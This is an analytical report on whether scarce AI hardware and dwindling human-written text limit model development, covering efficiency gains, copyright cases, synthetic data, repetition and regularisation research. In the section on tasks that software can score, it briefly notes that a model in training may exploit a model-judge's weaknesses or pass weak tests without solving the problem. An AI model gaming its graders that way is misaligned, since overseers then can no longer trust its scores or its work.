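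That looks like just enough, but the 90% confidence interval for the 3.2 runs from 1.5 to 6.8, so efficiency could be improving twice as fast as necessary or only half as fast. The estimate also covers only models that offered the best performance for their price when they were released. For all open models, the same calculation gives 1.9 for the mathematics test and 0.85 for the science test, which would mean efficiency fell slightly on the science test. Customers who always switch to the best-value model get the larger gain, but many have other reasons to stay with the model they use.

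The price declines are also per task, whereas the demand figure is in tokens. If a new model answers the same question with half as many tokens, and each token costs half as much, the price of the task falls fourfold. Only the lower cost per token helps a provider serve a given number of tokens, while the shorter answer reduces the number that customers need.

Developers can reduce the compute needed to serve users by training a small model for longer, or on a larger model's answers, until it performs as well as a model that takes more compute to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. This is worthwhile for a model with many users, but the extra training uses chips that could otherwise have served customers.

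All these estimates are for a fixed level of performance, but customers often want better performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models were larger and produced longer reasoning. A company that always uses the newest model may therefore need more hardware each year to do the same number of tasks.

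Anthropic says that, within its own product line, Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical work by about 25% compared with Fable 5. Efficiency accounted for only part of each reduction. Even if it had accounted for the full reductions, a 2.9-fold gain in a year would take slightly more than two improvements the size of Opus 5.5's, or almost four the size of Fable 5.1's.

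Greater efficiency has probably offset much of the gap between demand and hardware, but there is no good evidence that it has closed the gap or that efficiency will keep improving fast enough.

### Do cheaper tokens create more demand?

The main objection to relying on efficiency is that cheaper tokens make new uses worthwhile, so total demand for hardware may rise. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), sparse models, lower numerical precision and better serving software made new kinds of agent affordable, and the extra use kept systems congested.

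Whether greater efficiency reduces the need for hardware depends on how much more customers use AI as prices fall. If efficiency doubles and the price halves, providers need less hardware than before if use less than doubles, and more if it more than doubles. *State of AI* compared models on OpenRouter and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. On that trend, halving the price would raise use by about 4%, so providers would need just over half as much hardware as before.

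But that comparison almost certainly understates the rebound. Cheap models tend to be weaker, so their low price encourages use while their lower quality discourages it. The comparison doesn't show what happens when a model gets cheaper and its quality stays the same. The study found some evidence of a strong rebound among cheap but capable models, where people sent longer prompts and ran more attempts as prices fell. Its data come from one platform, and it did not try to establish cause.

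The tenfold growth in demand already includes any rebound from past price cuts, so adding a separate allowance for it would count the same tokens twice. But if efficiency improves faster than before, the rebound will probably make demand grow faster too, and the shortage may persist.

Optimists reply that this is growth, not a slowdown, and they are right that an efficiency gain lets products grow even if hardware stays scarce. Suppose a provider is running at full capacity when efficiency triples, and lower prices make customers want four times as many tokens. The provider can't meet all of that demand, but it can serve three times as many tokens as before. Without the efficiency gain, it could not have served any more.

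With ample hardware, though, use would have grown 300%. Scarcity has removed a third of that growth, which would count as a significant slowdown if it happened across the industry for a year. The rebound helps users and revenue, but it does not show that hardware has stopped limiting products. The provider also has little reason to pass on all its savings, since it can sell everything it produces at a higher price. Keeping prices up would limit the rebound and leave some new uses unaffordable.

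### Who is worse placed?

Most of these methods favour companies that are already large. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They can use their own chips first and rent out the rest.

OpenAI and Anthropic own little hardware but can sign contracts large enough to interest suppliers. They still depend on investors being willing to keep funding them. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

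A start-up can't promise Amazon $110 billion or spend years adapting its software to four kinds of chip. It has to either rent at short notice, when prices are highest, or sign a long contract and risk paying for servers it doesn't need. Efficiency helps start-ups more than the other strategies do. Gundlach and colleagues found that open models offered most of the best value at low and medium prices, and that closed models dominated only at the highest accuracy. A start-up can build a product on an open model without training its own.

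Chinese developers face American export controls as well as the general shortage. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Universities have the least room to adapt, because their budgets don't grow with the use of AI. Even testing other people's models has become expensive. Running a single model through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, can cost thousands of dollars, so comparing ten models can cost tens of thousands. Private firms such as Artificial Analysis now do much of this testing but publish only some of their data. A university can wait a year for a given level of performance to become five to ten times cheaper, but it will then be studying models that the leading companies have already replaced.

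## Is human-written training text running out?

More chips produce a better model only if there is enough data to train it on. Each generation of language models has trained on more text than the last, while people write new text at a fairly steady pace. In 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall AI progress. The best-known forecast, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), estimates that training datasets will probably match the whole stock of usable public text between 2026 and 2032. Evidence since then suggests that there is enough text for a few more years, but that good text is much scarcer.

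### How much text is on the web?

Villalobos and colleagues started with the indexed web, the pages that a search engine can find. They estimated that Google's index contains about 250 billion pages. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, shows that an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes. The stock is then:

tokens on the indexed web = pages × bytes per page ÷ bytes per token

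These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. But Google's index could have anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages. A simulation that allows for such uncertainties gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of that text is too poor to be useful. Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that developers could use 10–40% of it, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. But a model can learn from the same text more than once, and they counted this as worth up to five times as much text. If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is good enough and repetition triples its value, the usable stock is about 300 trillion tokens, which is their central figure, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Only about 100 trillion of those 300 trillion tokens are distinct text, and the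 rest is an allowance for repetition.

In 2022 the same researchers estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and predicted that developers would use it all by 2024. Their estimate rose thirtyfold in two years, mostly because other researchers had found that well-filtered web pages can train a model better than books and scientific papers, and that training on the same text more than once does little harm. The amount of usable text therefore depends heavily on what developers know how to use.

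### When will datasets match the stock?

The largest training datasets had 10–15 trillion tokens in 2024, and datasets had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2010. Villalobos and colleagues combined that trend with a projection based on expected growth in training compute. Their median estimate was that datasets would match the stock of human-written text in 2028.

When human-written text runs out depends more on how fast datasets grow than on how much text exists. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, having three times as much text would delay that date by only about 15 months. At that rate, going from 15 trillion tokens to 300 trillion would take three and a half years, but at 1.5-fold growth a year it would take more than seven.

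Epoch AI's list of dataset sizes runs to August 2025. Developers' own reports give more detail and cover later models: *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026), *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026).

| Open model | Date | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 trillion |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
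| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 8.2 trillion |
| K2-Horizon | November 2026 | 22 trillion, of which models wrote about 10 trillion |

Qwen3's dataset was 2.4 times the size of the one used for Llama 3 a year earlier, exactly matching the trend. No later model in the table had a larger one. If the trend had continued, the largest dataset would have nearly 150 trillion tokens by December 2026, four times as many as Qwen3's. If growth resumed now at the old rate, datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens in 2029, about two and a half years from now.

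The table leaves out the most important companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because they don't publish the sizes of their datasets. Epoch AI's list gives 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but Epoch AI probably calculated that figure from the model's estimated training compute. Dividing that compute by six times the model's roughly 5 billion active parameters gives almost the same number. If so, any compute that OpenAI used for later stages of training would make the figure larger than the amount of text the model saw.

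Token counts also aren't fully comparable between models. Motif 3's software for splitting text can treat several words as one token. The text it splits into 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the alternatives its developers compared.

### How much text does a training run need?

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a developer with a fixed amount of compute gets the best model by using about 20 training tokens per parameter. Since training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, the rule implies:

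training tokens = √(20 × compute ÷ 6)

| Training compute | Tokens | Parameters | Share of the 300 trillion stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 41 trillion | 2 trillion | 14% |
| 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 300 trillion | 15 trillion | 100% |
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 820 trillion | 41 trillion | 270% |

The top row matches xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI. The bottom row is the largest run that Epoch AI thought likely to be feasible by 2030. It takes 400 times as much compute as the top row but only 20 times as much text, because the model also has 20 times as many parameters. The larger run would still need 820 trillion tokens, which is far more than the central estimate of the stock but within the 90% range.

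A training run the size of Grok 4's may need less text than the rule implies, because some of the compute goes to stages after pre-training. If half did, pre-training would need 29 trillion tokens instead of 41 trillion.

Developers often depart from the rule because it covers only the cost of training, and a smaller model trained on more text costs less to serve. K2-Horizon's 3.7-billion-parameter version, for example, was trained on 22 trillion tokens, or about 5,800 per parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 670 per active parameter. A training run of that size, about 10²⁵ FLOP, would use fewer than 6 trillion tokens under the rule.

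This practice, called overtraining, uses up the stock sooner. Raising the number of tokens per parameter fivefold requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that fivefold overtraining would bring the date forward to 2027 and that hundredfold overtraining would have brought it to 2025. Nothing in the table suggests that developers reached hundredfold overtraining. K2-Horizon's smallest models went well beyond it, but small models need little text in total.

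If text runs short, developers can add parameters while keeping the dataset the same size. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before progress levelled off. That estimate rests on the 2022 scaling law, which assumes that a shortage of text hurts large and small models equally. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this assumption with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the shortage hurt larger models more. If frontier models behave the same way, the hundredfold estimate is too optimistic.

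### Which text may developers use?

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, so it misses much of social media. Website owners can also use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reports that the number of sites blocking AI crawlers rose sharply in mid-2023, as owners learned how developers were using their pages.

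A crawler can ignore a website's request not to collect its text unless the site also blocks it technically. The request may still have legal force in the European Union, where the 2019 copyright directive lets copyright owners opt out of commercial text mining. But blocking a crawler doesn't delete the copies it has already made, so these restrictions should mainly limit access to new text, such as news.

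Copyright could have a much larger effect, because it covers most of what people write. The Common Pile contains 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. At four bytes per token, that is about 2 trillion tokens, a twentieth of what the 2022 rule implies for a training run the size of Grok 4's. If developers needed permission for everything else, they would already be short of text.

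In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought, but not to keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

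Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He thought authors with better evidence would often win. In February, another judge had rejected a fair-use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, where Ross's legal search tool competed directly with the publisher's. All three were trial-court decisions, which don't bind other judges.

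Anthropic paid about 2.4 cents per token in the settlement, given that a 100,000-word book has about 125,000 tokens. At that price, a trillion tokens of books would cost $24 billion, more than twice what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Buying and scanning a $20 copy costs less than a hundredth of what the settlement paid per book. But books are a small source of text. All 500,000 in the settlement contain only about 60 billion tokens, so they are valuable for their quality rather than their volume.

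In 2024 Epoch AI expected copyright to have little effect on the total amount of text, partly because individual authors would struggle to sue. The Anthropic case weakens that argument, since a few authors sued on behalf of a whole class. Epoch AI also expected large publishers to sell licences, and by then OpenAI had agreements with Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media. DeepSeek says it trains on both licensed data and public web pages.

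PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* (2024) reported that developers were already competing for high-quality data and sometimes paying for it. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue estimates that developers now pay outside data suppliers about $7 billion a year and expects that to grow more than tenfold by 2030. The current figure is about a seventh of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026, so developers could afford to pay much more for data if it limited them more than compute did.

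### Could private data, images or video fill the gap?

Social media platforms and messaging apps each have about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens, according to Villalobos and colleagues. Adding both to the indexed web would delay the date by only about a year and a half, and developers are unlikely to get most of it. Training on users' messages would violate their privacy and invite lawsuits. WhatsApp's messages are also encrypted, so even its owner, Meta, can't read them. Social media posts are usually of lower quality than web pages. Competing companies also control the platforms, so no single developer could combine all the text.

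Paying people to write is possible but very expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying for text makes sense for small amounts of specialised material, but not for general pre-training.

Images and video are plentiful, but the number of tokens they provide depends on how a developer encodes them. Meta's Chameleon model turned each image into 1,024 tokens, while a more efficient method needs the equivalent of only 22 text tokens. Epoch AI used the lower figure for each image and each second of video. It estimated that about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video are online, which would provide roughly 400 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the indexed web. Villalobos and colleagues assumed more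 tokens per second and more video, and estimated 1,650 trillion. Even if all 1,650 trillion were as useful as text, they would delay the date when training data runs out by only about 20 months at the historical growth rate.

Nobody knows how well images and video can replace text. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on text and images together from the start of pre-training, and its developers say this improved its abilities with both. But a benefit from adding some images doesn't show that images could replace trillions of missing words.

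Developers can also get text by transcribing speech. People speak about 150 words a minute, or roughly three tokens a second. If someone were talking throughout all 10 trillion seconds of video, the transcripts would come to about 30 trillion tokens, slightly less than Qwen3's dataset. The actual total would be far lower, because many videos have little speech or repeat what others say. Epoch AI estimated that the web has at most a trillion seconds of public audio, which would add about 3 trillion tokens.

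Epoch AI estimated that text, images, video and audio would together provide between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, allowing for uncertainty about quality, repetition and encoding. The high end is 50 times the low end, which made data the most uncertain of the four limits on training that Epoch AI studied.

### Will good text run out first?

K2-Horizon's developers, at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, graded the quality of 6.75 trillion tokens of web text that they had already cleaned and stripped of duplicates. Three automatic classifiers scored each document, and the highest of the three scores determined its grade. Even with this generous method, only 0.98 trillion tokens, or 15%, received the top grade. A developer who wanted to train on 41 trillion tokens of such text would have to use the same text about 40 times.

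The web has more good text than that, since the collection contained 7.75 billion documents and Google's index has about 250 billion pages. Many of the other pages are duplicates or rubbish, and others are in languages the collection barely covers. But to fill their dataset, K2-Horizon's developers had models write about 10 trillion tokens instead of collecting more of these pages.

People rarely write down some of the things developers want a model to learn, so no amount of ordinary web text would provide enough of them. A mathematics page, for example, may give a solution without the false starts and checks that led to it. Step-by-step solutions make up nearly 17% of K2-Horizon's pre-training data, and A.X K2's developers added much more material on software engineering and using tools.

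The stock of human text is also becoming harder to separate from the rest of the web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated it from the number of web pages, without separating those written by people from those written by machines. DeepSeek's developers now filter out web pages that software has mass-produced, because training on them can make a model worse. As AI-written pages multiply, the web may keep growing without any increase in the human text that developers can easily find.

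Even human-written text has limited variety. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* notes that younger men wrote a disproportionate share of it. DeepSeek's developers collected more text in other languages for V4 to teach the model more about other cultures. A trillion extra tokens similar to those a model has already seen would help it much less than such new material. K2-Horizon's developers found that new and varied data brought their largest gains, and that the proportions of their sources mattered less.

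They also found that quantity still matters, because web text became more useful as models grew. Small models learned quickly from mathematics and worked examples but soon stopped benefiting. They projected that the mix that worked best for a model of 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst of three for one of 32 billion. Frontier models are much larger, so their developers probably have more to gain from additional web text, even of middling quality, than small-scale experiments suggest.

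## Can models keep improving without more human text?

A developer that runs short of good text can train on the same text several times, change the training method so that a model learns more from each token, or have models write additional text. It can also replace some of the text with tasks that software can score. Each of these methods helps to some extent, but nearly all of them use extra compute, and most of the controlled experiments are thousands of times smaller than a frontier training run.

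### What is a second pass worth?

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models to measure how quickly repeated text loses its value. They trained one version of their largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, on 178 billion tokens once, and another on 44 billion tokens four times, using the same compute. The second version's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, was only 0.5% higher.

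Later passes teach a model less. Muennighoff and colleagues described the decline with a formula:

effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and 15 is the value that best fitted the results. Four passes over a text are worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and unlimited passes no more than 16 times. Forty passes through K2-Horizon's top-graded web text would be worth about 15 trillion fresh tokens, roughly a third of what the 2022 rule implies for a run the size of Grok 4's.

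The formula leaves out the harm that repetition can do. A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it, and its predictions on new text get worse, which researchers call overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest version, the penalty is proportional to:

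passes after the first × parameters ÷ distinct tokens

The formula from Lovelace and colleagues recommends larger models and fewer passes over the data than the older formula does. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the older formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes, while the new one recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one predicted new text better.

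If overfitting depends on the ratio of parameters to tokens, frontier models should be fairly safe, because they train on several distinct tokens per parameter, whereas the 2.2-billion-parameter model had more than four parameters per token. But in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters and found that larger models gained less from repetition even when the ratio stayed the same. By their formula, at 20 tokens per parameter, unlimited repetition helps a 3-billion-parameter model about as much as two extra passes of fresh text would, but helps a trillion-parameter model only as much as a fifth of a pass.

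The trillion-parameter figure extrapolates the formula to a model more than a thousand times larger than those it was based on. A model with 8.7 billion parameters lost little from four passes over its data, which suggests that the decline is gentler than the formula predicts. This matters for the size of the text stock because the central estimate assumes that repetition triples the text's value. If repetition added only a fifth, datasets growing at their historical rate would reach the limit about a year sooner.

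### Regularisation, ensembles and distillation

Regularisation is any change to training that makes a model less likely to memorise its data. The most common kind, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. A parameter then stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up, so a quirk of one document cannot keep it large. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how much regularisation could help with only 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as 1,600 books, and no limit on compute.

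With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best setting for the larger model was about 30 times stronger. With that setting, larger models kept improving, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the standard method would have done with 2.1 times as much text.

Kim and colleagues then tried ensembles, training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Each model starts from different random parameters and processes the text in a different order, so the models make somewhat different mistakes, some of which cancel out in the average. Three models of 300 million parameters each did better than the researchers' estimate for a single model of unlimited size. Using five models of 1.4 billion parameters each improved results as much as having 3.75 times as much text. The paper's headline figure of 5.17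 times is an extrapolation to an unlimited number of unlimited-size models.

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of them. Distillation avoids most of that extra compute by training a single new model on text the ensemble generates, together with the original training text. A 300-million-parameter model trained this way kept 83% of the benefit of an eight-model ensemble.

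To improve on strong weight decay alone, Xu and colleagues had the model also predict each next token from a copy of the text with some earlier tokens hidden, so that it would rely less on memorised details. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, but it added a second round of calculation at every training step.

Frontier developers probably couldn't get similar gains on their full datasets. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 180,000 times as many as the 200 million in Kim and colleagues' main experiments. They found similar gains with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but their models were also very large for the amount of text. With 200 million tokens, the 1.4-billion-parameter model had seven parameters per token. At that ratio, a model trained on Qwen3's dataset would need about 250 trillion parameters, 250 times as many as Kimi K2.6.

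It would also need far too much compute. Training the 1.4-billion-parameter model for eight passes over 200 million tokens took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1,100 times the compute recommended for that much data under the 2022 rule. A training run with 1,100 times the compute of Grok 4's would be larger than any that Epoch AI thought likely to be feasible by 2030.

These methods look more practical for small, specialised datasets. Kim and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained in the usual way on all 73 billion tokens in the dataset averaged 39.2%.

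### Do diffusion models learn more from the same text?

A diffusion language model writes an answer by starting with a row of blanks and filling them in over several steps, whereas an ordinary language model predicts the next token. During training, software hides a random share of the tokens in a document, and the model learns to predict them from the text on both sides. The software hides different tokens on each pass through the document, so the model gets a new exercise every time.

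*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 diffusion models with 100 ordinary autoregressive models, trained on 25 to 100 million tokens. With 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes through the data, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. For diffusion models, repeated text was almost as good as new text for up to about 100 passes. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a billion-parameter diffusion model learned about as much from 0.5 billion tokens as an ordinary model did from 1.5 billion.

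But the ordinary models in these comparisons had only the usual weak regularisation. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with 257-million-parameter models and 100 million tokens, and got these losses:

| | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion model | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Strong weight decay removed the diffusion model's lead. The result is close to a tie, because a diffusion model's calculated loss can be higher than its true loss but not lower.

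Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, reached a similar conclusion with 0.6-billion-parameter models trained for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. On six tests, the ordinary model averaged 46.8% and the diffusion model 48.1%. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the ordinary model's average to 51.3%. Prabhudesai and colleagues had tried dropout without success, but only in the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. Gao and colleagues also saw little benefit there, and their gains came from dropout in the other layers.

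Most of the advantage of diffusion models therefore seems to come from regularisation, which ordinary models can also use. Training a diffusion model on a frontier developer's whole dataset also looks impractical. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that the training compute at which diffusion models overtake weakly regularised ordinary ones rises more than fourfold each time the amount of distinct text doubles. For 30 trillion tokens, their formula puts this threshold at about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP, or 80,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

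That figure may be much too high. Ni and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 10 billion tokens of Python code, and it overtook an ordinary model after using about a seventieth of the compute that the formula implies. But even a seventieth of 4 × 10³¹ FLOP exceeds the compute of the largest training run that Epoch AI expected to be feasible by 2030.

### Can models write their own training text?

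The most common kind of synthetic data is rewritten text. A developer asks a model to turn a web page into, say, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. The facts stay the same while the wording changes, so a model that trains on several versions is less likely to memorise any one of them.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Kim, Kotha and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite each document in a 200-million-token collection 32 times. With the rewrites, a 300-million-parameter model performed as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much original text, and further rewrites would probably have added little. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the figure to 1.64. Another method, in which the model wrote explanations to link the parts of each document, raised it to 1.80.

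*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with a 22-billion-parameter model and 10²² FLOP. A 1.7-billion-parameter model produced the rewritten text. Of the four mixtures tested, one with 32% rewritten text gave the best predictions on a broad range of text. The model trained on that mixture beat the rewriter on 10 of 16 kinds of text, even though it used a tenth of the rewriter's training compute.

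Some of this gain probably came from knowledge in the rewriter's own training data, so it doesn't prove that rewriting creates new knowledge. The rewriter had trained on code and mathematics that were scarce in the web text, and about a third of the average improvement over unrewritten text came from programming languages, one of the 16 categories.

A second experiment by Roberts and colleagues mostly avoids this problem. They started with 5 billion tokens of text and trained each rewriter only on that text and 1,000 sample rewrites by a stronger model. Each rewriter was no larger than the model it helped train. With enough compute, adding rewrites still beat repeating the original text at every size they tested, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% to 71% as the compute budget grew eightfold.

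Developers can also train a model first on artificial sequences unrelated to existing text, such as nested brackets. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) compared several such methods with ordinary training at equal compute. The artificial sequences gave some improvement at the smallest compute budget, but otherwise using the compute for natural text worked better, even when the model had already seen that text.

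### When does synthetic data cause model collapse?

Training on generated text can also make models worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, then a second on the first one's output, and repeated this for several generations. The models got steadily worse, which the researchers called model collapse. Any sample of generated text leaves out some rare words and facts, so the next model produces them even less often or not at all. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each generation's training data, the damage was minor.

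Keeping the original data matters because sampling errors accumulate without it. Suppose each model uses a sample of text to estimate how often a word occurs, and sampling adds an error with variance e. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, its estimate contains all the earlier errors plus a new one, so the variance after k generations is k × e.

Now suppose that each generation adds its text to everything that came before. The new sample makes up only 1/k of the data in generation k, so its error shifts the estimate by only 1/k as much and adds e/k² to the variance. The total is then:

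e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

If synthetic data is added to the real data, the variance never exceeds about 1.65e, where e is the variance after one generation. After ten generations, it is 1.55e, compared with 10e if synthetic data replaces the real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for linear regression and found the same pattern in small language models.

Kim and colleagues showed in 2025 that generated text can even help. They trained a 300-million-parameter model, had it generate text, and trained a new model of the same size on that text mixed with the original training text. The second model was much better than the first.

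Developers who rewrite text on purpose still have the originals, so they can easily avoid replacing them. New web pages are a greater risk, because it's hard to tell which ones a model wrote. For this reason, Roberts and colleagues used only pages archived before 2023. A developer can keep doing that, but its models will learn less about recent events.

### Tasks that software can score

Rewriting mostly rearranges what the original text and the rewriter already contain. Checking answers adds new information, because a checker can identify which of a model's attempts are correct even when the model can't. A model might write 20 solutions to a mathematics problem, and software can keep only those with the right final answer. Developers can also generate the problems, for example by choosing a solution first and then building an equation that has it, so they already know the correct answer.

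Reinforcement learning uses such scores directly. The model attempts a task several times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this raised its R1-Zero model's accuracy on a hard American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%, without using human-written solutions at that stage. But R1-Zero had already been pre-trained on trillions of tokens, most of them presumably human-written.

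Good tasks can become scarce too. In a common version of the method, the training software compares the attempts at a task with one another, so it learns nothing if they all pass or all fail. If a model succeeds with probability p and makes eight attempts, the chance that the task is useful is:

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

A task that a model solves 50% of the time is useful for training 99% of the time. At a success rate of 10% or 90%, that falls to 57%, and at 1% or 99%, to only 8%. Unlike an encyclopedia article, which is still useful for training the next model, a task loses most of its value once models almost always solve it. Developers therefore need a steady supply of harder tasks.

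Reliable graders may be even harder to find. Software can check a number or run a program, but it can't easily score a legal argument or a business plan. Developers can pay experts to write tasks and marking guides, and presumably some of their spending on outside data suppliers goes to this. They can also use another model as the judge, though the model in training may then learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Automatic tests have a similar flaw, since a program can pass a weak test without solving the intended problem.

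Nobody knows how far the skills models learn from mathematics and programming carry over to work that software can't score. If they carry over well, developers may need much less new human text. If they don't, models could keep improving quickly at programming while progress elsewhere still depends on human writing and judgement.

### How much compute does it take to save text?

Suppose a developer plans a training run the size of Grok 4's, with 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens. On 200,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, it would take about 72 days with fresh text. If the developer has less text, it can make up the difference with extra passes. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gives the cost:

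| Distinct text available | Passes needed | Extra compute | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 trillion tokens | 1 | none | 72 days |
| 20 trillion | 2.1 | 2% | 74 days |
| 10 trillion | 4.5 | 9% | 79 days |
| 5 trillion | 10.8 | 32% | 95 days |
| 3 trillion | 28.9 | 112% | 153 days |
| 2.5 trillion | impossible | – | – |

Halving the amount of text requires almost no extra compute, but further cuts require steeply more. With 3 trillion tokens, the developer needs more than twice the compute, and the world's stock of AI chips takes seven or eight months to grow that much. These compute estimates are probably too low, because the formula ignores overfitting. If Qin and colleagues' formula held at this size, even 20 trillion tokens would not be enough, however many passes the developer made.

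Rewriting can take less compute, depending on the size of the model that does it. Roberts and colleagues count two operations per parameter to read each token of the original and two more to write each token of the new version. If a developer has 10 trillion tokens and wants 31 trillion tokens of rewrites, a 100-billion-parameter rewriter adds about 2.5% to the compute of the training run. A rewriter as large as the new model adds 50%. These figures cover only producing the text, and the rewrites would probably be less useful for training than the same amount of fresh text. Writing also depends heavily on memory speed, so it may take more chip time than an estimate based on operations alone.

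Reinforcement learning has the same drawback, because the model has to write out every attempt. Writing them is inference, so it uses the same chips and scarce memory needed to serve customers. A pass-or-fail score also provides very little information for an attempt that may run to tens of thousands of tokens.

Scarce hardware therefore makes a shortage of text harder to overcome, but it also reduces the amount of text a developer can use. With half the compute, the ideal dataset is 29 trillion tokens. A developer with 5 trillion distinct tokens needs 17% extra compute for repetition instead of 32%, but gets a smaller and less capable model.

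## Do hardware limits slow the development of new frontier models?

A developer that is short of text can compensate for much of the shortage with extra compute, so compute largely determines how big the next frontier models can be. In 2024, Epoch AI asked how large a single training run could get by 2030, leaving aside whether anyone would pay for it. It concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. That is about 10,000 times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023, and roughly as big a jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, which would take it to the same figure in 2030, so Epoch AI was in effect predicting that physical limits would not break the trend this decade.

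### How large could a training run be by 2030?

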